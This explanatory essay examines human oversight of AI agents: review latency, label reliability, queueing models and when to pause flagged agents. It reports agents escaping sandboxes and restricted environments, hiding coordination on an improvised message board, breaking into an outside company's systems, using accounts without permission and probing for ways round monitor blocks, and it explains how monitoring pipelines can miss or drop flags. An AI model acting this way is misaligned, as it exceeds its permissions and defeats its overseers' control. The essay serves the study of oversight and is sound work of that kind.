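# Review speed and label reliability in human oversight of AI systems

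## What human review does in the oversight of AI systems

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when something goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls these two parts monitoring and intervening, and defines oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a particular task. A senior radiologist who audits software that reads head scans does this work, and so does an engineer at an AI company who monitors agents. Agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task by running commands, editing files and calling other software. They take far more steps than people can read, so automated monitors check most of the steps and pass a small share on to people.

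At the end of that chain, reviewers examine cases and record a decision or a label for each. A label is the recorded answer to a set question about the case, such as "harmful" or "first answer better". The decision settles what happens to the case, while the label stays on file, where the organisation may use it to judge its monitors or to train a model. Reviewers produce both in the same working hours, often from the same judgment, and they have to make decisions on time while keeping the meaning of labels consistent across reviewers and from month to month.

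### The path of a flagged action

In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training reached the live internet from an environment the company had meant to keep isolated. It exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

OpenAI's monitoring then raised a flag within 15 minutes. A flag is a signal from an automated monitor that an action or output may need attention. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how flags arise in the expanded system that OpenAI described in late October. First, classifiers that use little compute look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI has set them to catch as much as possible, even though this causes some false alarms. A second AI model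 then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use for signs of deception or unauthorised action. If it finds any, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code to examine the evidence. For the most advanced training runs, monitoring skips the classifiers and starts with the second model.

A flag that requires human review joins a queue. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in the September case, a human responder began to look three minutes after the flag. On a busy day, the wait for a free reviewer can be longer than the review itself. The reviewer then has to establish what happened and decide whether it calls for intervention before the team responds. In the September case, the team could investigate while the training run was still under way, and OpenAI afterwards paused its frontier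 reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns reward for success at tasks) to strengthen its safeguards.

Both time figures come from OpenAI itself. The 15 minutes run from the breach to the flag, and the three minutes from the flag to the start of human review. The decision and the response took more time, and the response is what stops the harm, so a company that reports only how quickly review began leaves out part of the delay.

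The label is the answer that stays in the record when a case like this closes. It is "real breach" or "false alarm", perhaps with a grade of severity.

### A decision and a piece of data

Approving an agent's command is the clearest example of a judgment used as a decision. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's log of internal incidents, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent found branches on the remote server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. A person reviewing that command has to notice that it affects more than the user's own machine, that it is hard to undo, and that the user may have meant only the local copies. The agent waits until the person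 answers, and a careless approval may delete a colleague's work.

Such refusals can also serve as test data. Anthropic built a test set of 52 dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or a flag had come afterwards. It used the set to test a classifier that decides in the user's place, and the classifier let 17% of the actions through. With only 52 cases, each label accounts for almost two percentage points, so a few doubtful labels would noticeably change the result. The set also excludes dangerous actions that an employee approved and nobody later flagged, so the 17% is a miss rate only among dangerous actions that somebody or something noticed. Random sampling helps find the ones that went unnoticed. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI sends for further review a random 5% of the activity that its first classifiers clear.

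Logged decisions can also be ambiguous. A user may deny a command because it is dangerous, because it is pointless, or because they are unsure and would rather not risk it, but the log records all three as "denied." Anthropic curated its 52 cases, and any log of denials needs similar review before it can serve as a list of harmful actions.

In the other standard example, the judgment is collected as data from the start. A reviewer reads a prompt and two model answers and says which is better. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual form, a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better"; some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. For training, developers commonly reduce the rating to which answer was preferred. They use many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer, and its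 scores then guide the training of the main model. Developers can also use the choices only to compare models.

Reviewers who compare two answers don't keep an agent waiting, but their work is still time-sensitive over a span of weeks. Vendors deliver comparisons in weekly batches, and Lambert warns that the data often goes stale if the team has no pipeline ready to take it, because comparisons are most useful for training a model when the answers come from that model or a closely related one.

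### Consent before the action, correction after it

In blocking review, such as the permission prompt in Claude Code, the AI system's action waits until the reviewer decides. In after-the-fact review, such as that of the September breach, the reviewer examines an action that has already run. IT Brief Australia describes OpenAI's after-the-fact review of its internal coding agents, in which a monitor built on a GPT-5.4 model reads each session within 30 minutes of its end and sends suspicious ones to people.

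After-the-fact review can consist almost entirely of labelling. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course over three months. Each tutor read anonymised logs of conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, long after the students had received their answers, and gave structured feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of this feedback before it went into the assistant, and the team used it for an update only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference.

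*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its account of human involvement on what happens if the reviewer does nothing, which is a separate question from whether the action waits. If the action requires a person's consent, that person is a gate, and the process yields no effective output without them. A person who can only correct is a switch. The process runs by default, and the person may prevent, change or override the output. Baum and Laux point to a well-known scale of automation from 2000 on which "executes if the human approves" and "gives the human a limited time to veto" are neighbouring steps, and argue that the person's role changes in kind between the two.

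Blocking review makes an action wait, either until a reviewer approves it or until a veto window closes. These two arrangements fail differently when the queue grows. If approval is required, a late review delays the action, whereas with a veto window the action goes ahead unreviewed. An organisation that promises to hold every action for human review should therefore also state what happens when no reviewer gets to it.

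Review can prevent an action only if it happens before the action takes effect, however much time has passed. On Baum and Laux's account, a reviewer who goes through a whole day's decisions in one batch can still stop any of them, provided that none takes effect before the batch is done. A reviewer who opens an email two seconds after an agent has sent it is too late to stop it. Whether review counts as prevention therefore depends on which action is being considered. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, its agents escaped a restricted environment and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Tribune reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. Review of that alert would have come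 too late to prevent the escape but well before the break-in. OpenAI ran this test itself on an incident it already knew about, so the result is better evidence about that incident than about future ones.

Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person with the power to interrupt may do more good than someone who has to approve every action, because clicking "approve" without judging provides no oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. It treats this as a sign of approval fatigue, although most of the prompts probably concern safe commands that should be approved. In August the company made automated checks by a classifier the default on several of its plans. Manual prompts return if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises people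 to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If arrangements like this spread, reviewers will see fewer cases, and a larger share of them will be difficult to judge.

### What makes a label subjective

A label is subjective when no outside fact settles the right answer in every case. Network records can show whether a model reached the internet, but not whether "clean up old branches" gave an agent permission to delete branches on a remote server. Two reviewers with all the logs may still disagree about that, because the answer depends on how broadly they read a loose instruction. Subjective questions have easy cases too. Few reviewers would hesitate if the user had added "including the remote ones". Interpreting the user's instructions is often the hard part of judging agents. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly recognised the danger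 but misjudged whether the user's words amounted to consent.

When a reviewer compares two solutions to a mathematical problem and only one is correct, a program can supply the label instead. In other comparisons, "first answer better" only ranks the two answers shown. Lambert stresses that both may be right or both wrong, so an auditor would be wrong to read the label as "first answer correct", though a model can still learn from the choice.

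Two labels on the same case may differ because of random inconsistency, where the same reviewer would answer differently on another day for no systematic reason. Lambert gives the example of two ChatGPT answers so similar in content that a choice between them is bound to be noisy.

A reviewer may also have a consistent bias, which the whole team may share. Lambert lists known biases toward long answers, certain kinds of formatting, answers with better openings, and answers that flatter the user or agree with what the user already believes. He warns that such biases pass easily into the trained model.

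Reviewers can also disagree because they hold different views, without either making a mistake. Both understand the question, read the case carefully, and would repeat their own answers a month later. For example, one reviewer may hold that an irreversible deletion always needs an explicit instruction, while another thinks that a developer who asks for a clean-up expects the server to be cleaned as well.

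An organisation cannot tell from two conflicting answers alone whether its reviewers make random errors, share a bias or hold different views, and each problem needs a different remedy. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the organisation has a settled policy on a class of borderline cases, and that a single reading gets the policy's answer wrong one time in five. If the errors are random and independent, the majority of three readings is wrong in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104 of cases, about half the error rate of a single reading. If all three reviewers share a bias and err on the same cases, the majority is still wrong one time in five, and the reviewers agree perfectly even when they are wrong. Better instructions might help in that case, but adding reviewers with the same bias won't. If the reviewers hold different views and no policy exists, there is no error rate to reduce. Someone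 with the authority has to set the policy, or the record has to keep both answers, because a majority vote would only hide the minority view.

### One pool of hours

Gaube and colleagues count the time available to reviewers among the organisational conditions for effective oversight, and the decision and the label place competing demands on that time. The quickest way to shorten a queue without hiring anyone is to spend less time on each case. But a hurried reviewer may read the command and skip the conversation that led to it, and in the branch-deletion case the question of consent depends entirely on that conversation. How much hurrying harms the judgments will depend on the cases, and some can be judged well from a quick reading.

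To measure how reliable its labels are, an organisation needs second readings, either by another reviewer or by the same one at a later date, and these take time away from new cases. For example, a hypothetical reviewer who works 480 minutes a day can do 60 readings at eight minutes each, or 80 at six. At eight minutes, if one case in five gets a second reading, the 60 readings cover only 50 new cases. The ten new cases that would otherwise have been read stay in the queue, where each may leave an agent idle or let an action continue that should have been stopped.

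A second reading of ten cases a day provides a modest amount of information. If reviewers make random errors on one case in five, two readings of a yes-or-no question disagree in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases, or about three of the ten. Three disagreements a day reveal little about any one reviewer, and it takes weeks of them to show whether cutting reviews from eight minutes to six has damaged the labels, while the shorter queue would be visible on the first afternoon.

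## Measuring how long review takes

Review latency is the time from an AI system's action to the end of the human response to it. It has three stages: action to flag, flag to start of review, and start of review to completed response. A slow monitor, a shortage of reviewers and a broken stop mechanism can each produce the same total latency, so an organisation must measure each stage separately to decide what to fix.

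*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's incident report on the September breach, which says the run ended 2.5 hours after a person began reviewing the flag. Including the 15 minutes before the flag and the three minutes between the flag and the start of review, review latency was as much as 2 hours and 48 minutes. The last stage, from the start of review to the end of the run, accounted for nearly nine-tenths of that time.

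A technical fault contributed to the delay. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that an automatic "kill switch" failed and that engineers stopped the run by hand. Neither account separates the time staff took to decide to stop the run from the time they took to stop it, so it is hard to judge how much a faster stop would help. Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Control Room shortens only the time between the instruction and the stop, so if staff spent most of the 2.5 hours working out what was happening, a similar case could still take hours.

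### Which times to record

Measurement should start when the action occurs, as recorded in the system's logs. The delay before a flag depends on how often the monitor checks. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI checks its most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents at the end of each turn (a stretch of uninterrupted work) and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. If an agent works for three hours without either event, an action in the first minute waits almost three hours for a check. The company is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. An action at a random moment would then wait up to 30 minutes, and on average no more than 15, plus the time the monitor takes to run.

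Some published figures measure time from a later point, such as detection. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that a model under evaluation had used real outside accounts and services without permission. OpenAI reports that the institute contained the activity within roughly one hour of detection. That figure excludes the time before detection, which may have been minutes or days.

The log of events between the flag and the review should show when the alert reached a person, when that person acknowledged it, and when they opened the case. Tom's Hardware describes the event three minutes after the September flag as a person "acknowledging" the alert, while OpenAI's report describes it as the person starting a review. On many alert systems an acknowledgement is one tap on a phone, so an organisation that treats it as the start of the review will understate the wait.

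Measuring the last stage requires the times of the decision, of any instruction to stop, and of someone's confirmation that the activity had stopped. It is not enough to record that a person has looked. According to OpenAI's account of the events that led up to the July incident, its agents improvised a message board whose first entry dates from 12 May. An internal team noticed the board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to the incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what the messages between agents meant. If the measurement had ended when the internal team noticed the activity, the record would have shown a latency of two or three weeks and a closed case, even though the problem was still there more than a month later.

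The choice of starting point can also distort comparisons between groups of cases. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) measures how long GitHub, a site where developers share code, takes to review public notices of security flaws. Some notices start as a report on GitHub and others in the US National Vulnerability Database, so the measured time starts from a different event for each route. The mean lag was 21.95 days for fixes associated with AI agents, 19.45 days for other fixes from the same period and 35.23 days for older ones. Such averages may differ because the groups used the two routes in different proportions, even if GitHub's review speed on each route stayed the same, so the study also gives a median for each route. It excluded 72 of the older notices, 66 because the recorded start was later than the review and the rest because the start was missing. A review desk will find similar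 errors in its own log if staff enter times by hand or its machines' clocks disagree, and it should report how many cases it excluded for this reason.

Agents that can alter files may also be able to alter the log. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which nobody can edit afterwards. Storing the timestamps the same way would protect the latency record too.

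### Typical cases, slow cases and open cases

In an invented week with 100 flags, reviewers close 90 of them ten minutes after the action and eight after four hours, and two are still open when the week ends. The mean for the 98 closed cases is 29 minutes, which matches none of them. The median, the time within which half the cases close, is ten minutes. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95 of the 100 cases close, is four hours. From these two figures, a manager can see that most cases close quickly and that a sizeable minority take a very long time.

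The two open cases have no finishing time, so they aren't included in the mean. If they finally close after six days, the mean for the week jumps from 29 minutes to almost three and a half hours. The median and the 95th percentile don't change, because both open cases were already among the slowest five. A team that judges itself by the mean of closed cases can improve its score by leaving hard cases open, so the report should also give the number of open cases and the age of the oldest. Statisticians call such cases censored because the organisation knows only that each will take at least as long as it has taken so far. Methods for survival data, such as the Kaplan–Meier estimate, use that partial information.

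The mean is still the right figure for calculating the total hours of delay, and the means of the three stages add up to the mean of the whole. Percentiles don't add up this way, because the case with the slowest flag is seldom also the case with the slowest response. The 95th percentile for the whole latency therefore has to come from the total times of individual cases.

These figures exclude actions that no monitor flagged. The July incident began in internal evaluations where OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring now covers most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal ones that use tools. A latency report should therefore state which systems it covers.

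Automated filters between the flag and the reviewer create a similar gap. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that later filters can discard a transcript that a monitor has correctly flagged. It adds that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer. A discarded flag has no review time, so the median doesn't include it, and the organisation would have to count such flags separately to track them.

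### Time-to-review-and-patch

Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which studies AI safety and tests AI companies' monitoring systems. Their November 2026 report is about what they call Handoff, the gradual transfer of AI research and development from a company's staff to its own agents. They want governments to be able to see how far Handoff has gone, and one measure they propose is "time-to-review-and-patch". It is the sum of the three stages of review latency: the lags from an agent's activity to the monitor's flag, from the flag to review, and from review to mitigation. Companies would report the measure to government, ideally with independent checks.

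Pistillo and colleagues argue for this measure because an agent can keep working until someone intervenes. They describe the interval as a window of temporary and unintended Handoff, during which a misaligned agent might interfere with research or with the tools that evaluate it. They also see the measure as a warning. If a surge of flags lengthens the total time, human reviewers may be close to the limit of what they can handle, and a government might want to step in before the harm spreads.

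The measure is defined as the time that people take to deal with issues "once AI monitors have correctly flagged them", but the sum also includes the time before the flag. A company with a slow monitor and a fast team could therefore score the same as one with a fast monitor and a slow team. Publishing the three lags separately would solve this. The definition also counts only correct flags, although reviewers spend time on false alarms too, and a badly tuned monitor can lengthen the queue when no agent has misbehaved.

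The total can also fall for bad reasons, such as reviewers hurrying or a company letting its agents close more flags without human review. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report separately the flags that agents resolve. They also pair the time measure with a test in which companies plant known flaws and count how many go undetected. The proposal is untried, and nobody yet knows how large a rise in the total would justify involving a government.

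Companies already publish parts of this measure. Anthropic states in its August 2026 risk report that reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript's creation, and within a few days early in a model's deployment. That covers the time up to review but not the response, and "almost always" could mean 90% or 99%. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI plans to alert staff within 30 minutes if its monitoring detects a problem, with an automatic pause if nobody resolves it. That wording leaves unclear whether the 30 minutes start when the agent acts or when the monitoring detects the problem.

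### How many flags reach a person

Anthropic reports that monitors on its most-used internal platform flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and that people review about 50. A personal blog post about the company's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an intermediate step in which a second-stage pipeline filters out false positives and passes the rest to researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems.

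The company doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues estimated it. If 100,000 flags are one or two in a thousand, there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people read between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of them. From OpenAI's published account, they infer that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions went to human review. All these percentages are estimates based on the companies' rounded figures, and they don't show that review is inadequate. Most of the transcripts presumably record ordinary work, and reading 50 could be enough if the filters reliably pass on the serious cases. Without the tests that GovAI says are missing, outsiders can't tell whether the filters do.

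Pistillo and colleagues then imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 reviews a week, clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks, almost two years, even if no new flags arrived. The average case would wait about 50 weeks.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that Anthropic's reviewers can do at most 50 reviews a week, when the company has published only how many they actually do. The authors accept that staff could work faster in an emergency but doubt that this would be enough. The example also assumes that a person must review all 5,000 flags. Anthropic's pipeline normally passes on about one flag in 2,000, and at that rate 5,000 flags would lead to two or three human reviews. In a real incident, the filters might be right to pass on many more flags, and the backlog could then be large. Thousands of flags might also have a single cause, and one decision to stop a run would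 settle them all.

### How waiting depends on workload

Little's law, which the American researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the number of open cases with the time each one takes. In the long run, the average number of cases in a system equals the rate at which cases arrive multiplied by the average time a case spends there:

L = λW

Suppose the 50 transcripts a week that reach Anthropic's reviewers wait three days on average. By Little's law, about 50 × 3/7 = 21 would then be waiting on average. The law holds regardless of how irregularly cases arrive, how long reviews take or what order reviewers take them in, as long as cases eventually leave and the backlog doesn't keep growing. A manager can use the law to check the records. If the log shows 20 arrivals an hour and a mean time of half an hour, there should be about ten open cases on average, and a count of 40 suggests that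 the log is missing some cases.

The Erlang C formula is the usual starting point for predicting the wait from the number of staff, which Little's law doesn't do. The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang developed it for telephone exchanges. It applies when equally fast reviewers share a single queue, and cases stay in that queue until a reviewer is free, with the oldest going first. Flags must also arrive independently at a steady average rate, and review times must follow an exponential distribution, which has many short reviews and a few long ones.

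Let c be the number of reviewers, μ the number of cases one reviewer can finish in an hour, and λ the number of flags an hour. Utilisation, the share of reviewers' total capacity that arriving cases take up, is ρ = λ/(cμ), and it must be below 1. With a = λ/μ, define

A = (aᶜ/c!) ÷ (1 − ρ)

B = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

The probability that a new case has to wait is A/(A + B). The mean wait before review is that probability divided by the spare capacity, cμ − λ.

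Take an invented desk with five reviewers who need ten minutes a case on average. Each can finish six cases an hour, so the desk can finish 30. If 24 flags arrive an hour, a = 4 and ρ = 0.8. Then A = (1,024/120) ÷ 0.2 = 42.67 and B = 1 + 4 + 8 + 10.67 + 10.67 = 34.33. The probability of waiting is 42.67/77 = 0.55. The spare capacity is six cases an hour, so the mean wait is 0.55/6 of an hour, or 5.5 minutes. The same steps for busier days give these results for the invented desk:

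| Flags an hour | Utilisation | Cases that wait | Mean wait | Median wait | 95th percentile | Average queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | 55% | 5.5 min | 1 min | 24 min | 2 cases |
| 27 | 90% | 76% | 15 min | 8 min | 54 min | 7 cases |
| 29 | 97% | 92% | 55 min | 36 min | 2 h 55 min | 27 cases |

Increasing the rate from 27 flags an hour to 29 adds only 7% more flags but more than triples the mean wait, mostly because spare capacity drops from three cases an hour to one. Reviewers can't save idle time for later, and once a queue has formed, only spare capacity can shrink it. At 30 flags an hour, the desk has no spare capacity, and the formula no longer gives a finite average wait. At 31, the queue grows by about one case an hour for as long as that rate lasts.

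Small changes in the work itself have the same effect. If reviews at the desk with 27 flags an hour take 11 minutes instead of ten, utilisation rises to 99% and the long-run mean wait goes from 15 minutes to more than three and a half hours. Second readings of old cases also use up reviewers' spare time. These waits are averages for a desk that runs without a break. Near full utilisation, the queue takes days or longer to reach those averages, so a team that starts each morning with an empty queue will see shorter waits.

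A shared queue makes waits much shorter. If each of the same five reviewers had a separate queue and received 4.8 flags an hour, the mean wait would be 40 minutes instead of 5.5, because one reviewer could be idle while a colleague had several cases waiting.

### When flags arrive together

Flags about AI agents often violate the assumption of independent arrivals. Many copies of one model may try the same forbidden shortcut on the same afternoon, or an update to a monitor may make it flag a harmless behavior in every session. Clustering lengthens the wait even if the hourly rate is unchanged, because the last case in each group has to wait for the others and several groups may come close together. If the invented desk still receives 24 flags an hour, but in six groups of four that arrive at random moments, the mean wait rises from 5.5 minutes to 18. At 27 flags an hour, it rises from 15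 minutes to 43.

A single large burst can take the rest of the day to clear. If 30 extra flags arrive at once at the desk that receives 24 an hour, the next case waits about an hour. The desk can review only six more cases an hour than it receives, so it takes around five hours to return to normal. At 27 flags an hour it takes ten hours, and at 29 it takes 30 hours.

Waiting can also create more flags. Pistillo and colleagues note that monitors with the power to block usually stop single actions, and the agent can then keep looking for a way around the block. Each attempt may raise another flag, so a long queue can increase the arrival rate. Erlang's formula omits this feedback because it treats the arrival rate as fixed. *Agents on the Patch Path* describes a related cause of congestion in security work, where coding agents produce patches faster and submissions arrive within a shorter period,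 but review capacity doesn't grow to match.

Grouping related flags into one case removes much of this load if the reviewer can see that they belong together. The desk should still keep each flag's timestamp, because the oldest one shows how long the activity has been going on.

### What the waiting costs

With blocking review, each open case leaves one agent idle, so Little's law gives the average number of idle agents. At 24 flags an hour, a case at the invented desk takes 15.5 minutes including the review itself, so an average of 24 × 15.5/60 = 6.2 agents are idle. The average rises to 11 at 27 flags an hour and 31 at 29. At 29 flags an hour, adding a sixth reviewer would cut the mean wait from 55 minutes to less than five and the number of idle agents from 31 to seven. Whether that justifies the reviewer's salary depends on what the 24 agents no longer idle would produce.

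Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Much of that time is probably spent waiting for the next instruction, not for safety review. As an upper limit on the time saved, a session with no waiting would finish in a fifth of the time, and one with half the waiting would finish in three-fifths. Gains of that size give companies a reason to remove people from the process, and Pistillo and colleagues expect long review times to push companies towards letting agents handle flags themselves.

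With after-the-fact review, the agent keeps working and can do harm until the review is finished. Suppose one flag in 20 at the invented desk concerns a real problem that continues until the reviewer has finished. On average, 0.3 such problems are under way at 24 flags an hour, 0.6 at 27 and 1.6 at 29. These figures exclude the time the monitor takes to raise the flag and the time staff need to stop the agent.

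Harm doesn't always grow in proportion to the delay. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a file can't make that loss worse while the flag waits. An agent that is copying private records does more damage every minute, and one that is searching for a way into another system may do nothing serious for 30 hours and then succeed. A review desk with a median wait of one minute could still fail to stop that last agent in time if the agent's flag were among the slowest 5% to be reviewed.

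## Choosing what waits for a person and what is stopped at once

A team that can't review every flag quickly can still choose what the AI system does in the meantime. The team can hold the action until a person decides, pause the system at once and review afterwards, let it run and review afterwards, or leave the decision to an automated reviewer. The best choice depends on how often the flags are right, how fast the harm grows and how disruptive an unnecessary interruption would be.

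### Four responses to a flag

In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, an agent that needs permission holds its action, and the request can stay pending indefinitely. The developer can also have the program save the session, exit and resume once the answer arrives. Every held action delays the work, even if the action is harmless. If the reviewer wrongly approves an action, the full harm follows, while a wrong refusal prevents whatever the action would have achieved.

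A pause takes effect before a person reviews the session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole session, pauses it when something looks wrong and alerts the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. Waiting for the user leaves the agent idle but does little other damage, even when the flag is correct, because the pause has stopped the harm. The pause doesn't undo anything the agent has already done, and the harm starts again if the user wrongly resumes the session.

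If the agent keeps running during review, a false alarm takes only the reviewer's time, but when the flag is correct, the harm grows with every minute of delay. A reviewer who wrongly clears a correct flag may remove the last chance to stop the agent, unless another flag follows.

An automated reviewer removes nearly all of the delay. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, an area with restricted access to files and the network, and needs approval to go beyond it. A second agent can now give that approval in the user's place. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval. The second agent approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after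 the other three, so a person faced three interruptions instead of 720.

The main drawback is then the reviewer's mistakes, because there is no other check before the action runs. In synthetic cases where an overeager agent tried something dangerous, such as an irreversible deletion, the automated reviewer denied 90.3% and let the rest through.

### Pausing against letting it run

Let p be the probability that a flag is right, h the harm per minute if it is right and the agent keeps running, and s the cost per minute of pausing an agent that was doing nothing wrong. W is the expected time until the reviewer has finished. The expected losses are:

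Let it run: p·h·W

Pause: (1 − p)·s·W

W appears in both and cancels out. Pausing is better when

p/(1 − p) > s/h

The left side is the odds that the flag is right. A longer wait raises both losses in the same proportion, so it never changes which is smaller.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a flag has probability p = 0.05 of being right, that letting a harmful agent run loses h = 100 units a minute, and that pausing a harmless one loses s = 2. The odds that the flag is right are 0.05/0.95 = 0.053, which is more than s/h = 0.02, so the team should pause the agent at once even though 19 flags in 20 are false alarms. The expected loss is 5 units a minute if the agent runs and 1.90 if it is paused. The two are equal when p = s/(s + h), which is about 2%.

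Some interruptions have a fixed cost that doesn't depend on the wait. Ending a training run, for example, may lose all the work since the last saved copy. If K is the cost of a wrongful stop, stopping is better than letting the agent run when

p·h·W > (1 − p)·K

With K = 500, the condition is 5W > 475, so if the team cannot pause the agent, stopping it is worthwhile only if the expected wait exceeds 95 minutes. If the team can pause it, pausing is better than stopping until the wait reaches K/s = 250 minutes.

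The results change with p, as these figures for the same invented case show:

| Probability that the flag is right | Let it run, per minute | Pause, per minute | Cheaper of the two | Costly stop beats letting it run if the wait exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.98 | Let it run | 495 min |
| 5% | 5.00 | 1.90 | Pause | 95 min |
| 20% | 20.00 | 1.60 | Pause | 20 min |

A team can estimate p from past reviews of the same kind of flag. If reviewers confirmed 30 of the last 600, p is about 5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. Pausing is the right choice across that range, but the limit for the costly stop could be anywhere from about 70 to 150 minutes. A monitor's score can't replace p unless someone has compared the scores with what reviewers found.

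Nobody will know h and s precisely, but choosing between pausing and running requires only their ratio. A manager who can't put a price on a minute of data theft may still be confident that it is at least 50 times worse than a minute of idle time.

### When the harm doesn't grow steadily

These formulas assume that harm grows at a constant rate, that a pause ends it immediately, that the reviewer then decides correctly, and that the wait is the same whether or not the agent is paused. They also assume that interrupting an agent that really is doing harm has no downside.

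Harm can vary over time. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, a 2025 paper on scheduling human review, points out that a harmful social media post does damage in proportion to its views, which arrive unpredictably. If most of a post's views come in its first hour, leaving it up for that hour does far more harm than leaving it up for an average hour that day.

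Pausing an agent also doesn't repair what went wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that a restored agent would have followed again. The counts are rough because a language model annotated the runs, but a reviewer should check that the cause of the flag is gone before resuming a paused agent.

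The formulas change most when the harm is immediate and irreversible. In an example from OpenAI, a model working on a research task had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then submitted its results to a public GitHub project. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions.

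Only holding the action beforehand prevents such harm. If H is the harm done at the moment of the action, holding is better than letting it through when

p·H > (1 − p)·s·W

The wait no longer cancels out, so a longer queue makes holding less worthwhile. With p = 0.05, s = 2 and H = 10,000, holding is worthwhile for waits of up to 263 minutes. Most requests for permission are harmless, however. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, the limit falls to five minutes.

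The natural alternative for such requests is an automated reviewer. If a human answer takes 15.5 minutes and each minute costs 2, holding a request costs about 31. An automated reviewer that misses 9.7% of dangerous actions has an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.097 × H per request, where 0.001 is the share of requests that are dangerous and H is the damage one dangerous action does. Even if the human reviewer never makes a mistake, the automated reviewer is cheaper unless H is more than about 320,000. This comparison leaves out the cost of wrong automated refusals. It also treats one loss of 320,000 as equal to a thousand losses of 320, so an organisation that couldn't survive the large loss should hold more actions than the formula implies.

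Systems should therefore hold only a few kinds of action for review. In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends sorting actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run without approval. Medium-risk actions also run, but the system notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person.

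### A stop that comes after the action

OpenAI also monitors agents that other companies build on its models through its API, the interface their software uses to send requests to a model. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for developers, describes this monitoring as asynchronous, meaning that it examines the model's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working. It can stop a conversation when it finds a possible problem, but the agent may already have completed an action by then, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it.

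The developer's own software carries out many of the actions that the model requests, and OpenAI can't stop them there. An alert that a request has been paused means only that OpenAI registered a block, not that execution stopped. OpenAI therefore tells developers to stop sending out further actions, keep the records and ask the responsible user to compare what the agent did with what the user wanted.

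The response to a flag also depends on a technical choice the developer may have made for other reasons. OpenAI can block further work only if it can recognise the next request as part of the same conversation, which requires the developer to preserve context in certain ways. Otherwise, requests through the Responses API can trigger an alert, but the conversation continues. This monitoring does not cover requests through another interface, Chat Completions, though other safety checks still apply.

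There is no general way to resume a conversation that the monitoring has stopped, so someone has to start the task again after a false alarm. The loss is therefore closer to the fixed K of a stop than to the s per minute of a pause. Interruptions by OpenAI's internal monitor for long sessions are less disruptive because the user can continue the same work. OpenAI still advises developers to require human approval before consequential actions.

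### Which cases a person should see

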